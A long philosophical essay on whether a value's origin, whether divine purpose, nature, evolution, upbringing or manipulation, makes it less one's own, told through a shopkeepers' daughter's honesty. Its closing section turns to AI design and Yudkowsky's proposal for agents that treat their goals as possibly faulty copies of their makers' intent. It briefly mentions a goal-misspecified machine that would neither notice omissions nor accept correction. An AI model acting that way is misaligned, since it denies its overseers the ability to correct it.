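Nagel admits that serving God is supposed to be different, because believers hope to share in God's glory and chickens don't share in the glory of coq au vin. A good maker would also be wiser than the people he made. If he gave the daughter her honesty for a purpose, that would be strong evidence that honesty is worth having, just as a trusted doctor's advice is strong evidence that a treatment is worth having. But the treatment is worth having because of what it does, and it would be worth having even if the doctor had never mentioned it.

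Plato raised the general problem in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Applied to cheating, the question is whether God forbids it because it is wrong, or it is wrong because he forbids it.

If God forbids cheating because it is wrong, the daughter's reason not to cheat is whatever makes it wrong, such as the customer's loss. God may tell her this reason and help her act on it, but she would have it anyway. If cheating is wrong only because God forbids it, his will is the source of her reason. But then he had no moral reason to forbid cheating rather than require it, and it is hard to say what believers are praising when they call him good.

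Metz notes that a purpose theorist can hold that God wants people to follow moral standards that don't depend on his will. Swinburne takes a middle position, that knowledge, friendship and helping others are good in any case, but God's commands can turn good deeds into duties. Visiting people in prison, for instance, might be good but optional until God commands it. This is a plausible account of how a benefactor's command can create a duty, but it relies on an obligation to be grateful to benefactors. God couldn't create that obligation merely by commanding gratitude, because people would need a reason to obey that command too.

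Other believers look for the source in God's character. Robert Adams proposed in 1973 that an action is wrong if it goes against the commands of a *loving* God, so an order to be cruel for its own sake would not bind anyone. Metz mentions a view, going back to Thomas Aquinas, that God's being is the model of all goodness. On this view, goodness does not depend on an arbitrary decision, because God did not choose what he is like. Both are serious answers to Socrates, but they make the maker's authority depend on what he is like, so a maker who had the same purpose without the love or the perfection would lack that authority.

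Metz ends up doubting purpose theory. He argues that if only God could give life meaning, it would have to be because God has some quality that nothing in nature shares. His best candidates are being outside time, unchanging, simple and infinite. He tentatively suggests that a being with these qualities could not have purposes.

C. S. Lewis drew a related distinction between human teachers in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in an essay on who should shape future generations' values. Lewis's example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country. Lewis compares a father who believes this to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who only finds it useful for his son to believe it is like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis would have to class the shopkeepers with the poultry-keepers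 unless they also thought cheating was wrong.

Most children would rather have had a father who believes what he teaches. But such a father doesn't claim that his son must serve *his* purposes. He thinks the same standard applies to them both, so if he were wrong about dying for one's country, he should want his son to ignore him. Carlsmith thinks Lewis's worry has real force if there is an objective morality, but criticises Lewis for not facing the possibility that there isn't one.

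### The wolf that asks why

Nature has no intentions, so it can't want anything from the daughter. But Aristotle thought we can tell what human beings are for by looking at what they characteristically do. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that carpenters and shoemakers have their own kind of work, as do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if human beings had none. He concludes that theirs is activity that follows reason, because plants also stay alive, and horses and oxen also perceive. Just as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well, a good human being does this activity well, and Aristotle concludes that the human good consists in doing so.

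Each step of Aristotle's argument is open to doubt. Carpenters choose their work and eyes serve a larger body, but a human being may have no function of either kind. Forging banknotes is unique to human beings and takes a good deal of reasoning, but nobody thinks that doing it well is part of a good life. Aristotle would say that the forger reasons badly about what to pursue, but then he needs some other way to tell good reasoning from bad. A person can also be an excellent example of their kind and still be miserable.

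Philippa Foot developed a modern version in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on Michael Thompson's work on how people describe living things. A sentence such as "the wolf hunts in packs" describes how a kind of creature lives and isn't a statistic about individuals. In the same way, "acorns grow into oaks" is true though hardly any acorn becomes an oak. Foot thinks these descriptions also give us standards for individuals. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots has something wrong with it, as does a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt.

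Foot tells the story of a Russian explorer, Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, whose servant had taken the job on condition that Maclay never photograph him. Maclay was strongly tempted to do so once while the man was asleep and would never have known, but he remembered the agreement and didn't take the picture. Although the photograph would have done no obvious harm, Foot thinks Maclay had good reason to keep his word, because human beings get much of what they need by relying on one another's binding promises.

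This is the best argument for judging the daughter's honesty by human nature. It would also explain why the shop's closing matters so little, since her parents would have been using a small part of what honesty does for people everywhere.

Foot starts from the argument that people who take value judgements to express attitudes can't make sense of how we evaluate plants. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* replies that they can, and that she and other followers of Aristotle greatly exaggerate the importance of such evaluations. A gardener can admire a weed as a fine specimen and then dig it up.

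In his essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell accepts the facts about wolves but doubts that they would persuade a wolf that acquired reason. Such a wolf could step back from its urge to hunt with the pack and ask why it should. It may agree that wolves need to hunt together and still wonder whether today's hunt needs *this* wolf, when it could stay in the shade and eat later. A truth about wolves in general doesn't settle what a particular wolf has reason to do, just as nobody can work out how many teeth a particular person has from the fact that human beings have thirty-two.

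Foot could reply that the standard changes once the wolf can reason. A reasoning creature lives well only if it acts on good reasons, and she thinks it makes no sense to demand a further reason for doing that. Thompson adds that we know our own form of life by living it, and don't have to observe it from outside as a naturalist observes wolves. On this reply, though, the wolf's reason to hunt is that the others would otherwise do its share of the work. The fact that wolves are pack animals explains why the situation arises, but it is no longer the wolf's reason. McDowell is happy with this result. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a second nature that lets them see certain things as reasons, and that their original nature limits what an upbringing can achieve without dictating it. Clewell, in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, compares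 Foot's approach with the kind McDowell and others favour, and argues that neither succeeds entirely on its own.

William FitzPatrick makes a different objection in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). Rosalind Hursthouse, another follower of Aristotle, lists four ends that a social animal's traits should promote: its survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. FitzPatrick argues that biological functions are not directed at the organism's good. Selection favours traits that get genes copied, and it promotes the organism's welfare only when that helps the copying. The male honeybee, for example, dies while mating, and by the standard of biological function nothing has gone wrong. If a readiness to cheat outsiders once helped people's genes to spread, it too has a biological function, and by that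 standard it is as good a trait as honesty.

Foot had said that she uses "function" to mean the part a trait plays in the lives that members of a species lead now, whereas an adaptation belongs to the species' history. This avoids FitzPatrick's conclusion about genes, but she still has to say why trust sets the standard when people have always lived by both trust and deceit, and biology can't answer that. She could point out that liars need honest people to succeed, while honest people don't need liars. That is a good argument for honesty, and the daughter could accept it without believing that she has a natural function.

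### Siding with selection

Hanson is tempted to look to biology for instructions, though most people who accept FitzPatrick's account would stop doing so. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, on Overcoming Bias, he starts from the fact that people's values suit the situations they usually meet but give them little help with very strange ones, such as the distant future. To work out what they want there, they have to extend the values they have, treating some of the influences that shaped them as part of who they are and others as random errors to remove.

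Hanson describes two extremes. At one, a person embraces every accident that ever affected her choices, including passing moods. At the other, she sees herself as the product of natural selection among genes and memes (pieces of culture that people copy from one another). Her core aim is then to keep winning that competition, and she counts anything in herself that won't help her descendants win as a mistake. Most people are somewhere in between, but Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for deciding where. He leans towards the second extreme because he finds it hard to embrace every accident. He grants that this may feel awkward, and asks what other principled options there are.

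The philosopher Agnes Callard questions the connection between selection and purpose in *Purposes*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with Hanson. She says that round stones tend to collect at the bottom of a hill even though the hill wasn't trying to get them there, and that evolution is no more able to have goals than a hill is. Hanson agrees that evolution has no goals, but says that people do, and that we should expect their goals to be ones that helped their ancestors reproduce.

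That expectation is a reasonable prediction about behaviour, but it offers little guidance about what to want. If people carry out many separate adaptations and don't pursue fitness, as Tooby and Cosmides argued, then winning at selection is not an aim that already underlies their others. Callard takes a purpose to be something that seems good to the person who has it. If her stones woke up at the bottom of the hill, they would be wrong to say they had meant to get there, but it would be just as odd for them to start looking for a lower hill.

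One reader of the blog replied with a choice between two futures, each lasting millions of years. In one, your descendants are small rodents that cannot think, and aliens who are fond of them carry them all over the galaxy. In the other, your descendants are intelligent people whom the aliens confine to Earth. The reader expects that you would choose the people, even though the rodents would be far more numerous. If so, you care about what your descendants are like as well as how many there are, and the reader asks whether you would also want them to be honest or kind.

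Hanson could point out that selection acts on memes as well as genes, and that rodents don't pass on anybody's ideas. But we can change the case so that the aliens also engrave your family's favourite sayings on the wall of every ship, where no one will ever read them. Then both your genes and your memes spread, and the future with people in it still looks better. Someone might prefer the ships, but that would be a preference like any other, and she couldn't claim that her history obliged her to have it.

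Hanson's dilemma also leaves out the option of sorting values by their content. Both of his extremes, and the line he looks for between them, sort values by what caused them. A woman who notices that she is impatient with her colleagues before lunch and kind to them afterwards will regard the impatience as the error, because she would rather be kind. She doesn't need a theory about which influence was closer to her evolutionary core. Street's constructivist tests values in the same way, by checking each judgement against the others, and this test is at least as principled as a wish to win.

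Hanson could object that she is only judging one accident by another. That is true, but a wish to win at selection would also be an accident, and another reader denied that it is inconsistent to admit that one's values are contingent and still apply them. Anyone who wants to win must also decide what counts as winning, which selection doesn't settle. A childless monk whose hymn millions of people sing has done well by memes and badly by genes. Hanson mentions open questions about how to weigh distant descendants and shared risks but regards them as details.

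His worry is more convincing about situations so strange that people have no settled view of them. In such cases, the daughter's values may not determine what she prefers. But if she has no view about how the far future should be arranged, it doesn't follow that she unconsciously favours the arrangement with the most descendants.

In Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, Hanson says that people now have a mess of habits and desires that used to lead to descendants. He predicts that after enough further evolution, their descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, because that aim is easier to apply in changing conditions. He accepts that someone may decline to compete, but says that such people will make up a shrinking share of the future. Only stopping evolution could prevent this, and he thinks that would require giving up too much.

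Suppose that half the couples in a country build bridges for everybody's benefit, and that the expense leaves them with 1.8 children each while other couples have 2.2. If builders marry builders and children take after their parents, builders make up 45% of the next generation and only about 27% after five generations. Someone who wants bridges to exist in the future therefore has a reason to care how many children bridge-builders have. This reason is instrumental, because it depends on her wanting bridges. It is also weaker when people can pass on a value by teaching, as the daughter can by teaching an unrelated apprentice to deal honestly.

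### Useful only to people who want it for itself

So far nobody has shown that the daughter's honesty must serve the purpose that produced it. It may still matter that honesty serves *some* purpose. Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that people can defend a value by showing what they need it for, and that honesty meets that need only if they value it as more than a means.

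Williams starts with an imaginary small society whose members are in different places at different times, so each knows things the others would like to know. For example, someone on a hill can see that the river has flooded. To pool what they know, they need to take care to get their beliefs right and to tell one another what they believe. Williams calls these two virtues Accuracy and Sincerity.

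A calculation helps explain why usefulness alone won't sustain values such as sincerity. Suppose each of 100 villagers learns one useful fact a week. A villager who shares her fact loses 1, because she can no longer exploit it alone, and each of the other 99 gains 0.1. If everybody shares, each person gains 9.9 from the others and loses 1, for a net gain of 8.9. But anyone who keeps quiet while the rest share gets the full 9.9. Villagers who valued sincerity only for its benefits to themselves would therefore all keep quiet and get nothing. If each gives sincerity a terminal weight of more than 1, they all share and get 8.9 each. Punishment could have a similar effect, but only where somebody notices the offence.

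Matthieu Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality". The practice serves its function only because the people who take part have other reasons for it. Queloz developed the idea in work on Williams and in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021). It lets him agree that honesty has a function without agreeing that an honest person should keep that function in mind. Sincerity wouldn't work for someone who asked before each conversation whether it was still useful.

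Williams says honesty has value in its own right if basic human purposes require, or nearly require, that people treat it as good in itself, and if people can do so coherently. To do so coherently, they must be able to make sense of honesty in terms of other things they care about, such as being trustworthy or not manipulating their friends. They can then learn why a society needs honesty and still have their own reasons for being honest. Otherwise their honesty would be merely a useful compulsion, which might well fail Korsgaard's test when they learned what it was for.

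This condition also helps with the problem raised by McDowell's wolf. The daughter knows that one lie won't destroy trust in her town, so the town's need for honest people doesn't settle what she should do when a particular customer overpays. Her reason has to be that this man would lose his money and that she would be taking advantage of him. The town's need explains why it is good that people are moved by such reasons.

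In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz extends the approach from values to concepts generally. He argues that people's reasons for using a concept depend on whether they need it, given their concerns, abilities and circumstances. Any of these can change, so the approach can count against an inherited concept as well as for it. For example, a concept of honour that obliges a man to duel might be useful where there are no courts but harmful where there are.

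A need can't vindicate a value if the need isn't worth meeting or if meeting it harms other people too much. The man who despises his neighbours may find that contempt keeps his family close, but only if they really feel it. His contempt is then self-effacing in Queloz's sense. But it harms the neighbours, and the family could probably find another way to be close. To judge his contempt, he has to ask who needs it and what it does to everyone else, and his verdict depends on what he thinks people are owed.

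The daughter's honesty does much better. Her parents wanted customers to trust her when nobody was watching, so it suited them for her to value honesty for its own sake. People outside the shop also need to rely on her, including her new employer, her friends and the strangers at the counter. To judge whether her honesty still has a point, she should consider its effect on these people. Her parents' plan is mainly useful for identifying rules that suited only the old shop. She would have to think again if honesty did real damage where she lived, for example if informers reported every true answer to the secret police.

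### Purposes that people take on

A source's purpose binds a person who has accepted it. In Swinburne's example, a parent gives his child money on condition that she uses it to buy a house. She can refuse the money, but once she has taken it she is obliged to buy a house.

Swinburne then extends this to gifts that their recipients could not refuse. Young children cannot accept or reject their upbringing, but since it is so good for them, he says, we rightly presume that they have accepted it, along with the obligations that go with it. He thinks the same is true of life. In his view, God gives life on condition that people obey him, and people who have used it for many years must be taken to have accepted it on those terms.

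This presumption is doubtful. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. You have enjoyed listening, and now they tell you it is your turn. Nozick denies that you have to give up your day, because you never agreed to the scheme. Parents do far more for their children than these neighbours do for you, and most people think grown-up children owe them something for it. But a debt of gratitude doesn't let the benefactor demand whatever he likes in return. The daughter may owe her parents visits and care when they are old, and it would be a large further step to say that she owes them an honesty that serves their trade.

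She could take on their purpose by making a promise. Suppose the shop had stayed open and her parents asked her, when they retired, to protect its good name. If she agreed, she would be bound to serve their purpose, which would require more of her than honesty does. She might have to refuse to stock a cheap, nasty tea even if it were accurately labelled. If her parents later released her from the promise, she could sell the tea, but cheating would still be wrong.

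An office works in much the same way. The treasurer of a charity for the blind can't give its money to a hungry man outside the door, even if she wants to, because she has agreed to look after the money for a particular purpose. She can give him her own money, or resign. The purpose governs what she does as treasurer, but she doesn't have to care about it for its own sake. If she finds the work dull but keeps proper accounts, she has done her duty. Religious vows are similar. A nun who takes them makes what she believes is her maker's purpose her own, as Metz's father hoped his daughter would.

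Acceptance counts only if the person knew roughly what she was agreeing to and could have refused. Even then, it can't create a duty to do just anything. When the daughter took a job in someone else's shop, she agreed to run the till for her employer's benefit, and she ought to do that carefully even on days when she doesn't care whether he makes a profit. But her agreement could never oblige her to overcharge the tourists if he told her to.

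## Judging whether the history of a value makes it less one's own

The daughter agreed to run her new employer's till, but her parents raised her to be honest before she was old enough to agree to anything. Even if she is right that cheating is wrong, and even if her honesty doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, she can still wonder whether it is really hers or only something her parents left in her.

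The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it now, however she acquired it. Alfred Mele and John Christman argued that how she acquired it matters too.

### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt's theory, first published in 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, as when a smoker wishes that cigarettes didn't tempt him. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order *volitions*, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if she wants to feel their craving so as to understand it, without wanting it to make her take the drug.

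Frankfurt compared three drug addicts who all crave the drug equally. The unwilling addict wants to resist the craving, and when he fails he feels that something other than himself has moved him. The willing addict, the only one of the three who has made the craving his own, is glad of it, and *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that he would do whatever was needed to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

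But a second-order desire is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. If it needs a third-order desire to support it, that one will need a fourth. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt's answer is that the person must be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at some still higher level. This stops the regress, because a lack of aversion needs no support. But someone who is too tired or incurious to object to her own desires is also satisfied in this sense.

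Frankfurt's view also makes it rather easy to disown a desire. He describes a man who would prefer to act on warm and generous feelings, but whose envy takes over. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, doubts that envy usually works like an outside force. He cites Gary Watson's remark that strong desires tend to seduce us rather than overpower us, and someone seduced by a desire has partly come to favor acting on it. If the daughter one day pockets a banknote while disapproving of herself, the greed is presumably her own too.

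### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case against Frankfurt concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy and believes that long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and then brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for work. She guesses that her old life had become dull, examines her values carefully and embraces them.

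Beth now passes Frankfurt's test, as Ann does. Yet most people would hesitate to call Beth's values her own. Since the two women are alike in every present respect that seems to matter, Mele concludes that the difference must lie in the past. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, compares this kind of claim to one about sunburn. Two burns may look the same, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. A person's weight doesn't depend on how she came to weigh that much. Mele thinks that whether a value is one's own depends on its history, as with sunburn, while Frankfurt thinks it doesn't, as with weight.

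Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, she would be responsible for acting on it as long as she was wholeheartedly behind it and it fitted in with the rest of her mind. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway, and that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts."

He was writing about moral responsibility, which is not quite the daughter's question. Nomy Arpaly points out that the dean violated Beth's autonomy by taking away the character she had made for herself, and that Beth may still be answerable for what she does now. Talbert discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that if she then injures you out of malice, she bears you ill will, and you can reasonably resent it without knowing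 where she got it. This is a good argument about blame, but Talbert acknowledges that a critic could still deny that the outlook behind the malice is Beth's own.

The dean had to override something that Beth wanted. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), the founder of a community doesn't need to do this, because he has conditioned its members since childhood to want only what they can have. They are so content that he calls it "the freest place on earth". McKenna quotes Robert Kane's objection that the members' purposes are not their own because they didn't originally create them. Taken strictly, this objection would apply to everyone, since no one creates their own first purposes. A narrower objection, that the members' wants depend on what the founder finds convenient to supply, is more convincing. If he closed the library, he could condition the next generation not to want to read.

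### What the past would have to be like

Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, describes Christman as starting from theories like Frankfurt's and adding a historical component. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire if:

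1. she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Ann meets all three conditions. Beth fails the first, because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had noticed what they were doing. If they had begun by drugging her into docility, she would have failed the second.

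These conditions concern only how a desire develops, so a desire that meets them once will always meet them. Mele objects using the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who freely makes herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, concludes from such cases that a person must also control whether she *keeps* a desire for it to be her own. Frankfurt's account avoids the objection because Alice now wants not to act on her craving.

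In a later book, Mele gave an account of what makes having a value inauthentic. As Weimer reports it, a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values. If Beth could have shed the dean's values within a week by reflecting on them, she would not count as compelled to have them.

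Christman also revised his test, so that a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection in light of how it arose. Brandt's exercise also had people consider how a desire arose, but its purpose was to test whether the desire was rational. Weimer objects that Christman's newer test will have trouble telling psychological twins apart, because their present minds determine how they would respond. Beth might learn everything about the brainwashing and decide, using the values it gave her, that the dean had done her a favour. She would then pass the test, and Christman would reach much the same verdict as Frankfurt.

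This kind of reflection is also difficult. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the worry that it requires more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The people in the Swedish park who explained opinions they had never expressed would have described their feelings about their upbringing just as fluently.

### Ordinary childhood and an instant adult

A four-year-old can't assess the values that adults teach her. If a value is hers only when she has reflected on it competently, her first values are not hers, and the later values she reaches by using them to reflect may not be hers either.

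Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, turns this into an argument about responsibility. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have performed a first action for which she was responsible. She can't have controlled how the character behind that action formed, because then she would already have been responsible for something earlier. Her character was entirely a matter of what Thomas Nagel called constitutive luck, or luck in the kind of person one is. Beth is in the same position just after the brainwashing, so Cyr argues that if a child can be responsible for that first action, Beth can be responsible for what she does too.

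Beth is an adult and the child is not, but this difference should make Beth more responsible, because she has greater powers of reasoning. To remove the difference, Cyr compares two boys who are exact duplicates. Little Tony is kind to his sister, and this is the first action for which he is responsible. Little Anton does the same thing, but somebody has just manipulated him into having Tony's values. Cyr sees no reason to give Tony credit for his kindness but deny it to Anton.

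Cyr challenges the idea that Anton's new values aren't his own because he lost his old ones. He uses some of Arpaly's examples of changes that people neither choose nor understand. Party-goers become contented hard workers as they get older, and people who never wanted a child begin to value parenthood the moment theirs is born. Hardly anyone would tell a new father that his love isn't really his, even though it may have bypassed his judgement completely and he may be unable to shed it. This is a problem for Mele unless some further condition in his account allows the father's love to count as his own.

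McKenna imagines a god who creates Suzie Instant, a healthy thirty-year-old with a full set of false memories. Like Swampman, she has no past. McKenna thinks such a person is possible, though he hesitates to call this clear. The same god creates Suzie Normal as a fertilised egg, and after thirty ordinary years she is an exact duplicate of Suzie Instant. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to say that only Suzie Normal acts freely, just because her history took thirty years and Suzie Instant's took a moment.

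If Ann, Beth and both Suzies are alike at the moment of choice, and Suzie Instant acts freely on her values, then Beth seems to as well. But someone who is surer that Beth does not act freely can conclude that Suzie Instant doesn't either. McKenna doesn't claim to have settled which conclusion to draw.

Mele's supporters could also treat the two women differently. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge for herself, but Suzie Instant had no such ability before she had her values, so the god had nothing to bypass. A very young child is closer to Suzie than to Beth, which would explain why raising a child seems so different from brainwashing a colleague, although neither the child nor the colleague chose the result. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza can't give this reply, because they hold that a responsible agent must at some earlier time have *taken* responsibility for the way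 she makes decisions, and Suzie Instant has never done so.

Cyr proposes that history can't cancel a person's responsibility but can reduce it. A boy who has already endorsed his friendship with his sister is more responsible for being kind to her than little Tony is. If the same holds for ownership, a value can be slightly one's own at first and become more so. Suppose that Beth spends ten years arguing with her friends about how much she works, and twice turns down a chance to work less after thinking hard about it. Her values would then owe a good deal to her own judgement, even though they began with the dean. A critic who says that she has only been repeating his choice should explain why Ann, who also had to start with values she didn't choose, has been doing anything better.

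### Sour grapes

Circumstances can shape what people want without anybody planning it. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought this adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

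Elster was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the vine, because he doesn't want the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

Unlike the fox, some people adjust deliberately when they can't reach a goal. A runner with a ruined knee may decide to take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster called this character planning. The runner knows what she is doing and can still say that running was wonderful. Besides changing what he wants, the fox has formed a belief about how the grapes taste without evidence.

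Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people who have been deprived all their lives may learn to want little, so a survey that asks whether they are satisfied can miss their deprivation. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for lower pay than men received and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum doesn't condemn every adaptation. She thinks a child who longs to fly like a bird is better off giving up the wish. She distinguishes Jayamma's case from the child's by relying on a view about what every person should be able to do and be. LibreTexts points out that Elster's notion refers only to a process and involves no such standard.

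Critics worry about her standard. If officials may discount what a poor woman says she wants because poverty shaped it, they can overrule her whenever she disagrees with them, and they will seldom examine their own preferences as closely as hers. They may also misread her. A labourer who takes low pay without complaint may want more but know that she would lose her job if she complained. In that case there is nothing wrong with her preferences, and she is making the best of bad options.

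The objection is a good one against deciding for people, but Sen and Nussbaum can use the idea without doing that, by recommending that better-paid work be made available and seeing who takes it. If Jayamma takes it gladly, nobody has overruled her. If she turns it down, knowing what it involves and free to change her mind, that is evidence that she prefers what she has for reasons of her own. If an official chose for her instead, the preference behind that choice would certainly not be hers, even if her current preference is not fully hers either.

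### What people think of implanted values

The cases of Beth and Suzie depend on what readers find natural to say, and philosophers may not be typical readers. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, therefore ran three experiments about a woman called Sally. Some participants read that Sally became a bad person without being manipulated. Others read that she had worked to become a good person until psychologists reversed her values, leaving her psychologically almost identical to the first Sally.

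In one comparison, 58% of the people who read about the manipulated Sally denied that she was morally responsible, and another 9% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 3% of those who read a version without manipulation denied it. In the manipulation group, 54% said Sally did not deserve punishment, compared with 4% in the other group. So most people side with Mele, though about a third still held the manipulated Sally responsible, as Frankfurt would.

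The two Sallys differed in more than the manipulation, since one had tried to be good and the other hadn't. Taylor and Maranges admit this and say they couldn't avoid it in a story about a complete reversal of character. They also looked at why people excused the manipulated Sally. Participants' belief that she had less free will accounted for the difference, but the idea that she had become a different person did not.

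Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations for why people might think a manipulated agent has less free will. They may be responding to her lack of ultimate control over her actions, or to damage that the manipulation has done to her psychological capacities. If the first explanation is right, the daughter has reason to worry, because nobody who had a childhood has ultimate control. If the second is right, she has much less reason to worry, since her parents left her able to think.

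These questions about responsibility and punishment don't directly measure whether people thought Sally's cruelty was authentic. Research on whether someone is still the same person after a change comes a little closer. One of its standard cases is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed for the worse after an iron rod went through his head. Taylor and Maranges note that in earlier studies, people tended to say a man was no longer the same person if his character had deteriorated, but not if it had improved.

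In the *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, William Hirstein suggests that Gage may have been a different person because he had lost rational capacities vital to identity. This might explain part of the asymmetry, if readers imagine brain damage when they hear of a decline but not of an improvement. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* connects the effect to concepts such as hip-hop, which people associate with characteristic values. A listener may grant that a song has the beat and the rhymes but still deny that it is truly hip-hop. Similarly, people might say that Gage was the same man in one sense but not in another.

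If people decide whether a value is someone's own partly by whether it changed that person for the better, they will probably call the daughter's honesty her own but hesitate to say the same of the man's contempt for his neighbours, even though both learned these values from their parents. Their verdict would then reflect what they think of honesty, and the daughter would learn little from it about her upbringing.

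### Whether the daughter's honesty is hers

On Frankfurt's view, her honesty is her own if she is now glad to be honest, whatever her upbringing. It would not be her own if she handed back each overpayment resentfully and wished to be rid of the scruple, as the unwilling addict wishes to be rid of his craving.

If history matters, several things about her upbringing could make the value less her own. Suppose that at sixteen she had decided, after thinking it over, that small cheats were harmless, and her parents had then paid a hypnotist to make her unable to consider cheating. They would have bypassed a judgement she had already made, and she would be in Beth's position. Or suppose they had kept her away from anyone who might disagree with them and punished her for asking questions. She might never have resisted, but Christman's second condition does not count a lack of resistance caused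 by such treatment.

Her actual parents praised and scolded a small child who couldn't yet judge for herself, so they had very little to bypass. When she was older, she could ask them what the rule was for. Christman's first condition is harder to apply, because at five she couldn't have attended to the process as he requires. It makes more sense to ask how she would have reacted at fourteen if her parents had told her they taught her honesty to please the customers. She might have rolled her eyes, but she would hardly have felt that they were manipulating her mind against her will.

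On either view, the shopkeepers' wish for customers doesn't affect whether the value is her own. Devoted parents who hired the hypnotist for her own good would have made the value less her own than shopkeepers who wanted to sell groceries and answered her questions.

She should also check for sour grapes. In a small shop where every customer knew her, she probably couldn't have got away with cheating, and she may have consoled herself by thinking that cheats are never happy. Now she serves tourists who won't come back. If she has met one or two cheerful cheats and still doesn't want to be one, her honesty doesn't depend on having been unable to cheat.

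Even if the value failed one of these tests, she would not have to give it up. Beth has a serious grievance against the dean, but if he sent the brainwashers back to restore her old values without asking, he would bypass her judgement a second time. He owes her the truth about what he did, and whatever time and help she needs to decide how she wants to live. The daughter has known the truth about the shop for years, and she has had plenty of chances to cheat since it closed.

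## Designing an agent that asks why it was given its values

The daughter can set aside what her parents had in mind because she values honesty for its own sake. People who build an artificial agent may not want it to be that independent. If they leave something out of its goals, they would like it to notice the omission, or at least let them correct it. The machine that wants giant cheesecakes would do neither. Some researchers have therefore tried to design an agent that treats its values as possibly faulty copies of what somebody intended.

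### Tracing a goal back to its makers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called his design "causal validity semantics", where "semantics" means the way the agent interprets its own goals. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the document, the agent treats its goals as hypotheses that can be wrong or incomplete, and what the programmers tell it as evidence about those goals. If an agent took its current goals to be correct by definition, any change to them would conflict with them. The programmers also give the agent the principles behind the goals, so that it can guess what they would say about a new case. Causal validity semantics extends this approach to the agent's whole design, including the way it reasons about goals.

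Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with typing. An AI is typing "friendly" and has reached "fr" when a stray "q" appears. The AI may check whether "frqendly" is somehow better than the word it planned. If it finds no reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and carries on. It should treat its own goals the same way. If a programmer's finger slips, or radiation flips a bit in its memory, the resulting goal doesn't reflect anything the programmers intended, so the agent discounts it. A badly conceived design also counts as an error if it makes the agent act in ways its programmers didn't expect.

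Yudkowsky (2002) shows how this might work in *Re*, an email to a mailing list, through an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. They discuss some AIs that couldn't understand what was missing, and whose programmers were horrified to find that they had built them wrongly. The programmer tells Aileen that such horror is a sign that the programmers made a mistake in building the AI.

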